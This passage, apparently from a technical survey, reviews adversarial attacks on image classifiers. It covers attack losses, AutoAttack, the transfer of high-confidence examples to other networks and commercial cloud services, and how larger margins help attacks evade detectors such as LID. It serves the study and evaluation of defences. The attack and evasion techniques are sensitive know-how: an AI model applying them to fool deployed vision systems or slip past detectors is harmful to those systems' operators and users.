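The numerator is the margin again, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the ratio unchanged. For the cat photo with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves DLR at −0.5 but reduces the total weight in the cross-entropy gradient from 0.335 to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

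DLR achieves this by discarding the scale of the logits, which confidence depends on. Suppose the attack succeeds and the logits become 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for fox. DLR is 0.5, and the model's confidence in "dog" is 66.5%. If the logits are 20, 10 and 0 instead, DLR is still 0.5, but confidence is 99.995%. DLR is therefore well suited to finding errors but is a poor measure of how confident they are.

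A targeted version replaces the leading rival with a chosen class t and changes the denominator so that the loss cannot become constant:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the margin and DLR losses use only a few of the logits, and they prefer to keep cross-entropy and correct the numerical errors in computing its gradient. An earlier loss by Yu's group, MIFPE, divides all the logits by the gap between the top two before applying softmax. The gap between the top two scaled logits is then always exactly 1, which keeps the gradient large enough to compute.

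The choice of 1 was a guess, but it worked. In the 2025 paper, Yu and colleagues look for the scaled lead T that makes the gradient largest relative to the rounding error. With two classes and an attack that has not yet succeeded, this means maximising T/(1 + e^T), which peaks at T ≈ 1.28, close to the guess of 1. They report that the new version outperforms cross-entropy, the margin, DLR and the original MIFPE on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

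### The effect on measured robustness

Croce and Hein tested the three losses with the same attack, APGD, and the same number of steps and restarts. Across 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, average accuracy under attack was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. For models trained to resist L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

Some gaps are very large, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network still classified correctly. It includes Atzmon's network, the standard adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, one defence by Zhang and Xu, and another by Pang and colleagues.

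| Defence | No attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 87 | 45 | 46 | 46 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81 | 79 | 40 | 45 |
| Zhang and Xu | 90 | 69 | 64 | 49 |
| Pang and colleagues | 94 | 86 | under 1 | under 1 |

Cross-entropy works slightly better than the other two losses on Madry's network. This fits the finding by Gowal and colleagues that cross-entropy and the margin loss do about equally well on most models. On Pang's network, cross-entropy makes the model look nearly invulnerable, but the other two losses break it almost completely. A tester cannot know beforehand which kind of model they have, which is a good reason to try more than one loss.

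The margin loss can also fail. On individual models, it left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. One known problem is that the loss has a term for the true class and a term for its rival, and the gradient of one can dominate the other. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a remedy by Ma and colleagues, who use only one term for the first half of the steps and then add the other.

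Another failure comes from always chasing the nearest rival. Gowal and colleagues illustrate it with a one-dimensional input and three classes. Suppose the attacker can change the input by any δ between −1 and 1, and the two wrong classes trail the true class by these amounts:

z₁ − z₀ = −1 + 0.8δ and z₂ − z₀ = −1 − 1.5δ

If the attack starts at a positive δ, class 1 is the closer wrong class, so the attack moves toward it and fails at δ = 1, where the margin is −0.2. If it starts at a negative δ, it moves toward class 2 and succeeds at δ = −1 with a margin of 0.5. Two random starts succeed 75% of the time, whereas making one attempt for each wrong class always succeeds. In a million random linear models with three classes, two random starts found 96.2% of the available errors.

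Gowal and colleagues prove that targeting every class in turn finds the best attack on any linear model, provided the set of permitted changes is convex. They cannot prove this for deep networks, and they can construct cases where the ordinary attack does better. In practice, though, targeting every class worked well and reduced the accuracy of Madry's CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%.

AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled from this work, reached 44.04% on the same network. It runs APGD with untargeted cross-entropy, APGD with targeted DLR on the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, the minimal-distance attack Fast Adaptive Boundary, also with nine targets, and Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and needs no gradient. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

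Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models without random components. They measured lower accuracy than the defenders had published for 48 of the models, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for 8. The loss doesn't account for all of this drop, because the step sizes, the targeting and the mixture of methods changed too. Targeting alone reduced the accuracy of Zhang and Xu's model under DLR from 49% to 38%.

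Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model, while cross-entropy was once 89 points behind. Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy in the set mainly for defences with random components, which can give a different answer for the same image each time. Against such a defence, it helps to push the true class's probability as low as possible, because barely crossing the boundary is not enough. Cross-entropy beat untargeted DLR by 0.6 to 5.4 points on all nine randomised set-ups they tested.

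### Errors beyond 100% confidence

Once the softmax output rounds to 1, further growth in the logits no longer shows in the confidence score. Ozbulak and colleagues demonstrated this with a photo of an arctic fox, which ResNet-50 classified correctly with 99% confidence. Its top two logits were about 20 and 5. The researchers then raised the logit for "radio" step by step. They used the gradient of the logit itself instead of the cross-entropy, so the gradient did not shrink as the network's confidence rose.

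Across three stages of this process, the top logit rises from about 100 to 500 and then to 4,000, while the second-highest rises only from about 10 to 40. Softmax gives a confidence of 1 at every stage. No genuine photo had a logit above about 52 for any class, or above about 23 for "radio". An image would therefore be reported with "100% confidence" whether its top logit was about twice the highest genuine logit or nearly eighty times it.

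Ozbulak and colleagues tested whether the hidden differences matter, using 2,500 ImageNet photos that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly. They attacked each network in turn for at least 500 steps. After every step they recorded the top logit, the confidence, and whether the altered image also fooled the other two networks. Confidence reached 100% almost immediately, but the share of images that transferred to the other networks kept rising long afterwards.

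In a second version, they raised the scores of two wrong classes together, always pushing harder on the lower one. This method produced their "radio" image with 57% confidence. In the plotted run from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, transfer rose as before but average confidence stayed near 0.6 throughout, so anyone judging the images by confidence would have called them all weak.

The experiment has two limitations. Ozbulak and colleagues removed the 200 to 500 images in each pairing that had not transferred by the end, so the curves reach 100% by construction. They also put no limit on the size of the change, apart from keeping pixel values valid. Each further step raises the logit but also alters the image more, and the larger change alone might improve transfer. The results show that confidence doesn't track transfer, but they don't show that large logits cause transfer.

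Raw logits are not a satisfactory replacement either. Ozbulak and colleagues note that the average top logit falls quickly when an attack raises several classes at once, and they call for a measure that accounts for both the size of the logits and their distribution.

Much of the confusion comes from using "strong" to mean both that the true class scores far below the winner and that one wrong class scores far above all others. Confidence measures only the second, and it stops doing so once softmax rounds to 1. In the apple photo that was classified as a "radio", the top two logits were about 523 and 522, and the third was only about 14. Both top classes were wrong, so the true class trailed by roughly 500 or more, and the cross-entropy was just as extreme. Confidence was still only 57%, because the winning class led its nearest rival by about 0.3, less than the rounded logits suggest.

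### Why networks can be so sure of a wrong answer

Whatever loss an attacker chooses, it can produce an error with 99.9% confidence only if the network assigns such a score to some input the attacker can reach. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for high scores without starting from a photo. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of images and keeps a changed image whenever the network scores it higher for some class than any previous image.

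For a network that classifies handwritten digits, this method took fewer than 50 rounds to produce images that looked like static but were classified with at least 99.99% confidence, for every digit. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photos, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence over its 1,000 classes was 21.6%, although 45 classes had an image above 99%. The researchers then evolved regular patterns with symmetry and repetition, which raised the median to 88.1% after 5,000 rounds.

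These fooling images have no true class, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, but they do show what raises the network's confidence. An evolved "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and an evolved "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the repeated elements, confidence often dropped slightly, which suggests that the network was adding up local features and making little use of the overall shape.

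Their explanation is that a classifier learns boundaries between classes, and each class gets all the space on its side of the boundary, which can be far larger than the part that training images occupy. An image far from the boundary can score very highly without resembling anything in the training set. A model that also learned how likely an image is to occur could discount such scores, but in 2014 no model of that kind worked on images as varied as ImageNet's.

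The number of similar classes may also matter. Cats and dogs were the hardest ImageNet classes to fool, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may be because softmax divides the probability among so many breeds. An image can score highly as one kind of spaniel only if it scores low as all the others. They also suggest that the network may have learned cats and dogs better because it was trained on more images of them.

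Retraining on fooling images did not help the digit network, which was as easy to fool after 15 rounds as before. For the ImageNet network, one round reduced the median confidence on newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. Part of that reduction came from the network learning to detect the patterns' style, since it also rejected 45 of 70 evolved pictures that people could recognise.

Training against small perturbations does not solve the problem either. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) started from random noise and took 100 gradient steps towards each class. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks labelled the resulting images with 100% confidence, for every digit and every CIFAR-10 class.

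Galloway and colleagues argue that an overconfident model is more likely to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, but their own result suggests a weaker connection. Madry's networks were among the best available at resisting small changes to real images, yet they still classified noise with complete confidence. A model can evidently be overconfident far from its training data without being especially vulnerable close to it.

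The same distinction limits what Hein and colleagues' theorem about scaled-up inputs can explain. To see how far an input has to be scaled, they multiplied random noise by larger and larger numbers until ReLU networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photos of house numbers. Most of these inputs exceed the valid pixel range, but after the researchers brought them back into it, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

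That result helps to explain fooling images, but it explains much less about adversarial examples within a small budget, where the distances are much shorter. A noise image the size of a CIFAR-10 photo has an L2 length of about 32, so multiplying it by 8.1 moves it an L2 distance of about 227. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can move an image an L2 distance of at most 1.74. The theorem guarantees that confidence rises eventually, but it gives no rate, and the rate matters most within a small budget. It also doesn't identify which class will receive the high confidence, and that class could be the right one.

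Goodfellow and colleagues gave a better explanation for errors on images close to a photo, which is that tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up to a large change in the logits. Both explanations rely on networks behaving linearly, but Hein's depends on how far the linear region extends, while Goodfellow's depends on how steeply the logits change near real images.

Hein and colleagues provide some evidence that the two are separate. They trained networks to spread their probability evenly over the classes on noise images and on the nearby images that drew the highest confidence. The theorem still applies to these networks, and the CIFAR-10 network still reached 99.9% confidence when noise images were scaled up by a median factor of 45.3. But its average confidence on adversarial examples fell from 100% to 63%, and that of the house-number network fell from 100% to 37%. The theorem holds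 with or without the new training, so it cannot explain these drops. The tests allowed an L∞ distance of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. An attack aimed directly at confidence might have found errors with higher confidence in the retrained networks.

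## Whether confident errors carry over to other models and survive noise

An adversarial example made on a surrogate model transfers if it also fools the target model. Even when both models learned the same task from similar data, their decision boundaries differ a little. An image that has only just crossed the surrogate's boundary may still be on the correct side of the target's. A larger margin on the surrogate makes this less likely.

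Two linear classifiers illustrate how far past the surrogate's boundary an attacker must go to fool the target too. As before, the surrogate's weight vector has length 5 and the true class leads by 2. Suppose the target has the same weight length and the same lead, but its weights point in a different direction. A step straight towards the surrogate's boundary then changes the target's margin by a smaller amount, scaled by the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. (The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) After a move of distance d, the wrong class's margin is 5d − 2 on the surrogate and 5d × cosine − 2 on the target.

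| κ on the surrogate | Distance | Target's margin, cosine 0.6 | Target's margin, cosine 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 13 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

The minimal-distance image fools neither target. For the target with a cosine of 0.6, the attack transfers once κ exceeds 1.33, which is 79% confidence on the surrogate. For the target with a cosine of 0.2, κ must exceed 8, which is 99.97% confidence. If the cosine is zero or negative, the attack does not transfer at any κ.

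In this example, a larger κ always means a larger change to the image, so either could be why the attack transfers. Many experiments on real networks have the same problem.

### The distillation test

Carlini and Wagner used transfer to break defensive distillation, a defence that had looked very strong. The defender first trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T, and records the probabilities it gives for the training images. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, also at temperature T, and sets the temperature to 1 after training. The second network has learned logits about T times larger than usual to compensate for the division, and at a temperature of 1 they are no longer scaled down. At T = 100, the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

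Defensive distillation makes the logits so large that the gradients of the usual losses round to zero. In the original tests on handwritten digits, raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 cut an earlier attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack works on the logits and succeeded every time. The distance it had to move an input had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05), so distillation had made adversarial examples harder for the earlier attack to find without moving them much further from the original inputs.

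Carlini and Wagner's second attack on defensive distillation didn't use the distilled network's gradients. They trained two ordinary digit networks, each on half of the training data, attacked one with κ between 0 and 40, and tested the resulting images on the other. The success rate rose linearly until κ reached about 20, then stayed near 100%. When they replaced the second network with a distilled one, the attack still transferred, but it reached 100% only at κ = 40. With ten classes, κ = 7 already guarantees more than 99% confidence on the first network, so about two-thirds of the rise in transfer between the ordinary networks came after confidence had nearly levelled off.

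The distilled network may have required twice the κ because training on softened probabilities gave it a decision boundary less like an ordinary network's. Its larger logits can't explain the difference, since multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 doesn't move its decision boundary, and Carlini and Wagner measured κ on the ordinary network.

They recommend testing any new defence by making high-confidence adversarial examples on an unprotected network and showing that they fail on the protected one. The result can depend on κ. In *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020), a defence called Target Training stopped κ = 0 examples from transferring on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. At κ = 40, it still stopped them on the digits but not on CIFAR-10.

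### Fooling photo-forensics networks

Forensic networks detect whether someone has edited a photo, and several early studies found that adversarial examples rarely transferred between them. In *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics* (2020), Li, Tondi and colleagues suspected that this was because attack software usually stops as soon as the label changes. They changed the stopping rule of four standard attacks so that each continued until the logit for "unedited" exceeded the logit for "edited" by a chosen margin.

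The table shows two of their results for the Carlini and Wagner attack. The networks detect median filtering, a kind of smoothing, in the first and resizing in the second. Image quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, and a drop of 20 decibels means the typical change to a pixel is ten times larger.

| Task | Margin on the source network | Transfer rate | Image quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
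| Median filtering | 0 | 8.4% | 69.1 |
| Median filtering | 12 | 50.6% | 54.6 |
| Median filtering | 13 | 91.2% | 48.1 |
| Resizing | 0 | 0.4% | 68.3 |
| Resizing | 50 | 82.4% | 45.9 |
| Resizing | 80 | 85.2% | 39.3 |
| Resizing | 100 | 80.4% | 34.0 |

In the median-filtering test, the typical change grew about elevenfold but was still only about one brightness level out of 255, so the attacker got a much higher transfer rate while still changing the images very little. In the resizing test, the transfer rate fell slightly at the largest margin. Li and colleagues suggest that some images had moved so far that they crossed the target's boundary twice and ended up back in the correct class. When they swapped the source and target networks in the resizing test, the transfer rate never rose much above 20%, which they attribute to nearly vanishing gradients.

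Li and colleagues did not hold the size of the change fixed, but some of their results have similar image quality and different margins. In the median-filtering test, at an image quality of about 48 decibels, one attack with a margin of 12 transferred 71% of the time and another with a margin of 13 transferred 91% of the time. This suggests that the margin itself has some effect. But in a resizing test between two copies of one network trained on different photo collections, the attack with the larger margin transferred less often. At about 46 decibels, projected gradient descent with a margin of 40 transferred 54% of the time, and the Carlini and Wagner attack with a margin of 50 transferred 39% of the time. The attacks differ in more than their margins, so neither comparison can isolate the margin's effect.

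### Gradients, and the choice of surrogate

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, asked what governs transfer when the budget is fixed. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε moves the image a distance ε along ĝ. If the target's loss is close to linear over that distance, it rises by

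ε × ‖g‖ × cosine of the angle between ĝ and g

An attacker with full access to the target would get ε × ‖g‖. Transfer therefore depends on the size of the target's gradient, which measures its sensitivity, and on how well the two gradients align.

The surrogate's confidence does not appear in this formula. Suppose two surrogates have gradients that point the same way, but one gradient is ten times longer. With the same budget, the attacker produces the same image from either surrogate, so the chance of fooling the target is the same, even though the margin rises ten times as much on the steeper surrogate. To the extent that networks are linear, raising κ on a given surrogate helps the attack transfer only because it makes the attacker change the image more.

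Demontis and colleagues add a third factor for nonlinear models, the variability of the surrogate's loss. They measure how much the loss at a given point changes when they retrain the surrogate on a different sample of data. If the loss changes a lot, the attack may have found a peak that exists only in that surrogate.

They tested these ideas on images of the digits 8 and 9, with separate training sets of 5,900 images for the target and the surrogate. The models included linear classifiers, small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees), each in a simpler and a more complex version. Simpler targets had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack. Simpler surrogates had more stable losses, and attacks made on them transferred better on average, even when the surrogate had only a fifth of the training data. Attacks also tended to transfer better when the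 surrogate's gradients were more closely aligned with the target's. The main findings held for Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to each app.

The same experiments included a random forest that small changes could easily fool. One of its decision trees classified a digit as an 8 or a 9 depending on whether a particular pixel's value exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack can transfer without much margin if the target's decision boundary is that close to the original input.

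Demontis and colleagues used confidence-maximising attacks throughout, saying it was "widely acknowledged" that these transfer better. Their paper explains a good deal about transfer, but it is not evidence for that claim because they didn't run minimal-distance attacks for comparison.

More recent work partly supports Demontis and colleagues' advice to use simple surrogates. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), AlexNet, the simplest kind of network tested, was the best source for 8 of 14 attacks, while large networks such as DenseNet-201 were among the worst. But *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) found that a surrogate could also be too simple, because attacks made on a 34-layer ResNet transferred to a VGG-16 network better than those made on 18-layer or 50-layer versions. Demontis and colleagues' most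 complex neural surrogate had two hidden layers, and Mao's group found that such a network was only about 15% accurate on their ten-class photo task.

### Larger margins within a fixed budget

Studies of targeted transfer come closer to separating margin from distance. Targeted transfer is hard because the second model has to make one particular mistake. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) compared losses on 1,000 ImageNet-style photos with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Cross-entropy stalls once the target class's probability is close to 1, so the paper also tested a "logit loss", which leaves out softmax and raises the target class's logit.

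After 20 steps, attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 transferred 27% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and 29% with the logit loss. After 300 steps, the rates were 43% and 73%. Earlier researchers had usually stopped after 20 steps or fewer, so they missed most of the difference.

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, traced the problem to the margin. With cross-entropy, the target class's lead rises quickly and then levels off, at about 10 in their example. Dividing the logits by 5 before applying softmax lets the lead keep growing. They used the same budget and 300 steps, and measured how often the second network chose the target class:

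| Source → second network | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | Cross-entropy, logits divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 42.7% | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 29.1% | 62.4% | 66.1% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 4.6% | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 11.6% | 6.9% |
| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

Confidence on the source network can't explain these differences, because all three attacks push it close to its maximum. Ozbulak and colleagues saw much the same thing when they raised logits without limiting the change, but here the L∞ budget is fixed. Weng and colleagues also tried the opposite adjustment, doubling the logits, which makes softmax level off sooner. Transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 then fell from 42.7% to 19.5%.

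This is the best evidence that margin matters apart from distance, but it has gaps. A fixed L∞ budget does not fix the L2 distance, since one attack may push more pixels to the limit than another. The choice of loss also changes which features the attack adds to the image. Zhao and colleagues found that raising κ in the Carlini and Wagner loss generally improved transfer at first and then reduced it, and that this loss always did worse than the logit loss. They suggest that lowering the other classes' logits interferes with raising the target's. If so, transfer depends on the size of the target's logit as well as its lead over the other classes.

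The advantage of the logit loss also depends on the attacker's goal. When Zhao and colleagues targeted the class that the network already ranked second, cross-entropy succeeded more often than the logit loss (90% against 84%). When they targeted the least likely class, the logit loss succeeded more often (53% against 25%). They then sent 100 altered images to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. The logit loss produced the chosen label for 18 images and cross-entropy for 7, but each removed the correct label from 51, so the larger logit made no difference in this test for an attacker who would accept any wrong answer.

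Later work finds that larger margins still help, but other methods also improve transfer. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) reports further gains from rescaling the logits, although the best way to rescale them depends on the source network. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes a finished adversarial image and averages over the fine-tuning steps. For images made on DenseNet-121 with plain cross-entropy, this raised the targeted success rate on VGG-16 from 11.3% to 50.3%.

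### When confidence on the surrogate predicts little

The strongest evidence against using κ to predict transfer comes from commercial systems. Mao and colleagues made 36,000 adversarial images for each of two tasks, using 180 combinations of surrogate and attack, and sent them to services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They measured the gap between the surrogate's top two classes in both logits and softmax probability. The logit gap, which is κ, did not significantly predict success (p = 0.303), while the softmax gap did (p = 0.002). Images with a larger κ were no more likely to fool Amazon's or Alibaba's service.

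This looks like the reverse of what Weng and colleagues found, but the two studies compared different things. Mao's group pooled images from many surrogates, and logit scales differ between networks. In the forensics experiments on median filtering, a margin of 13 on one source network gave 91% transfer, while another needed a margin of 100 to reach 84%. Pooling κ values mixes these scales, whereas softmax puts every network on a scale from 0 to 1. Mao's sample also included many images from minimal-distance attacks. The softmax gap can separate barely misclassified images from clearly misclassified ones, but not images that are all near 100% confidence, as in Weng's experiments. So κ seems useful for comparing attacks on one surrogate, and softmax confidence for spotting images that have only just crossed the decision boundary.

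Distance may explain much of Mao's result too. Across their attacks, the L2 size of the change had a correlation above 0.8 with how often the services stopped giving the correct label, while the correlation for L∞ size was at most 0.41. They then ran an attack without gradients, which moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random and tried again, up to 1,000 times, until the surrogate made a mistake. The resulting images fooled Google's service 39% of the time, Baidu's 37%, Alibaba's 25% and Amazon's 17%, which was better than many gradient-based attacks with the same L∞ limit.

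Some of what researchers count as transfer may therefore be ordinary damage to the image. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) similarly argues that a heavily altered image can fall outside the range of images a classifier was built for, in which case other classifiers would get it wrong too. The paper also found transfer rates as low as 6% for the Carlini and Wagner attack at κ = 0 and for several versions of projected gradient descent. The low rates for projected gradient descent don't fit the simple account well, because that attack doesn't stop at the boundary.

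Some models resist transferred attacks regardless of the margin. Weng and colleagues tried their larger-margin attacks on two networks trained on adversarial examples. Targeted attacks crafted on ResNet-50 succeeded at most 1.2% of the time on either network, compared with 93% on an ordinary DenseNet-121.

Average transfer rates are also a poor guide to whether an attack on a single image will transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated how likely attacks on particular images were to transfer. No image had an expected targeted transfer rate above 0.6, and very few reached 0.8 even when any wrong class counted as success. The paper concludes that it is hard to predict whether an individual adversarial example will transfer. An attacker who gets only one attempt can't rely on a high confidence score from the surrogate.

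### Noise, compression and cameras

A similar argument applies when the model stays the same and the image changes. Suppose random noise shifts the linear classifier's margin by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The noise then restores the correct label for half of the images exactly on the boundary, 16% of those with a margin of 1, and about 0.1% of those with a margin of 3. It changes the label of the original photo, which has a margin of −2, only about 2% of the time. Noise is therefore much more likely to correct a minimal-distance error than to cause a new one.

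Blurring and compression also remove part of the attacker's change, because they discard fine detail. If blurring removes half of the change but doesn't affect the original photo's score, the linear classifier's margin falls from 5d − 2 to 2.5d − 2. The margin of a boundary image, at a distance of 0.4, drops to −1, so the image is classified correctly again. To succeed, the attacker needs a distance of more than 0.8, which means a κ above 2. If blurring removes 90% of the change, κ must be above 18. A camera adds noise, blurs the picture and changes its angle and lighting, so an attack through a camera needs a margin large enough to survive all of these at once.

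In real networks, confidence in a wrong answer can depend on changes to the image that are easy to destroy. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and gave the photos to an ImageNet classifier. Many still fooled it, but those made with the single-step fast gradient sign method survived better than those made with iterative attacks, even though iterative attacks are usually more effective on the original files. In digital tests, noise, blur and JPEG compression undid many more adversarial examples than changes in brightness and contrast, which undid few.

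Kurakin's group repeated the photo test using only images that the network had misclassified with high confidence. With iterative attacks, these images fooled the network less often after being photographed than randomly chosen images did. The researchers suspected that iterative attacks reach very high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel changes, which photographing the image destroys. Mao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in transfer: the single-step method worked better than projected gradient descent against the cloud services.

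An attacker can prepare for such changes with the diverse-inputs method, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step so that the attack has to work on many versions of it. Zhao and colleagues found that this method alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while two other common techniques made little difference on their own. In the forensics experiments, the diverse-inputs method sometimes did worse than requiring a larger margin. In one test on detectors of image resizing, it transferred 9% of the time at 33 decibels, while the Carlini and Wagner attack with a margin of 17 transferred 40% of the time with a smaller change to the image (37 decibels). Li and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary and suggest combining them.

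## Which adversarial examples detectors catch

An adversarial example that fools the model may still have to get past a detector, a separate test that flags suspicious inputs. The simplest detector is a threshold on the confidence score. Others also use the activations, which are the values that a network's internal layers compute, or check how the answer changes under small disturbances.

A detector's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows about it. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes an oblivious attacker, who does not know the detector exists and attacks only the classifier, from a white-box attacker, who knows how the detector works and can mount an adaptive attack, one that targets the classifier and the detector together. A detector that stops oblivious attacks may fail completely against adaptive ones.

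A detector must also avoid flagging clean images, so researchers often report how many adversarial examples it catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 5% of clean images. Another common measure is the AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

### What detectors look for

Kernel density, a detector proposed by Feinman and colleagues, compares an image with the training images of the class that the network predicts:

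density(x) = average of exp(−‖zᵢ − z‖² / σ²) over those training images

Here z and zᵢ are the last hidden layer's activations for the image and for a training image, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. If σ is 1, a training image at a distance of 0.5 contributes 0.78 and one at a distance of 2 contributes 0.02. An adversarial example should have a low density, on the assumption that it lies far from genuine members of the class it is mistaken for.

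The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues makes a similar assumption but summarises each class by its average activations and their spread. It measures distance relative to that spread, so a gap of 5 is large for a feature that typically varies by 1 within a class and small for one that typically varies by 10.

Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, ignores how far away the neighbours are and looks at how their distances compare with one another. For an image x, the detector finds the k nearest clean images in a random batch and computes

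LID(x) = −1 / ( (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) )

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and r_k is the distance to the farthest of the k. Suppose k is 4. Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7, while distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. The second pattern is typical of points scattered through many dimensions, where most neighbours are almost equally far away. Xingjun Ma and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, found that adversarial examples had higher LID than normal images. Their detector computes LID in every layer and feeds the results to logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns how much weight to give each one.

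Feature attribution measures how much each pixel contributed to a model's prediction. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much the predicted class's probability fell. These scores were more spread out on adversarial images than on clean ones. Yang's group suspect that attacks push images into an unstable region, where small changes have large effects.

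Randomised inference tests for instability more directly. The defender runs the network a second time with random errors in its calculations and compares the two outputs. A large difference suggests an adversarial example.

These descriptions all fit an image that has only just crossed the decision boundary. A confidence-maximising attack can move the image much further into the wrong class, where it may have close neighbours and a stable label.

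### The robot test

In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) saw this happen when they attacked the vision system of the humanoid robot iCub. The system uses a pre-trained network to turn each image into 4,096 features, and a separate classifier recognises objects from those features. As a defence, the researchers chose a classifier whose score for each class falls with distance from the training examples. The system rejected an image if no class had a positive score.

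Biggio and Roli report a test of the defence on 28 objects, using an attack that maximises the wrong class's lead within a given L2 limit on the change to the image. The defence worked only against small changes, because larger ones made the features indistinguishable from those of the target class. It also caused some extra mistakes on unaltered images. The attacker did not need to know about the defence, because an attack that raises the target class's score also tends to satisfy its rule.

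Melis and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses. Some adversarial examples fall in a "blind spot", a region that the classifier assigns to a class despite having few training examples there. A better classifier can reject these. Others fall among genuine examples of the wrong class, and the defender can detect them only by changing the features, which for the iCub robot means at least retraining the network. The rejection rule was still useful, because the attacker needed a much larger change to fool the robot as often as before.

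### How κ affects neighbour distances

LID had performed well against five attacks, but Ma's group had trained and tested it on Carlini and Wagner examples with κ = 0. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested it on high-confidence examples in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Their attack was oblivious and changed each CIFAR-10 pixel value by at most 0.015, about half the usual limit. The attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and LID passed 97% of the altered images as harmless. LID also passed 98% of unaltered images, so it barely distinguished between the two.

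A detector trained on low-confidence examples might only need better training data, so Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained a separate detector for each attack and each value of κ, and tested it on examples made with the same settings. They also tried EAD, a variant of the Carlini and Wagner attack that penalises the total change to all the pixels as well as the L2 distance. The attacks were again oblivious. The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples the detectors caught.

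| κ | CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10, EAD | Digits, Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner, detector trained on all five κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 43 | 59 | 45 |
| 10 | 65 | 60 | 54 | 43 |
| 20 | 43 | 47 | 37 | 43 |
| 30 | 43 | 44 | 31 | 44 |
| 40 | 40 | 41 | 49 | 42 |

On CIFAR-10, detection of Carlini and Wagner examples fell from 89% to 40% as κ rose, even though each detector had trained on examples with the same κ it was tested on. Nearly all of the drop came before κ reached 20. Lu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for these figures, but the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell, from 99% to 83%.

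Factors other than confidence also affect detection. EAD examples with κ = 0 were about as hard to detect as Carlini and Wagner examples with κ = 40. On handwritten digits, detection recovered at the highest κ.

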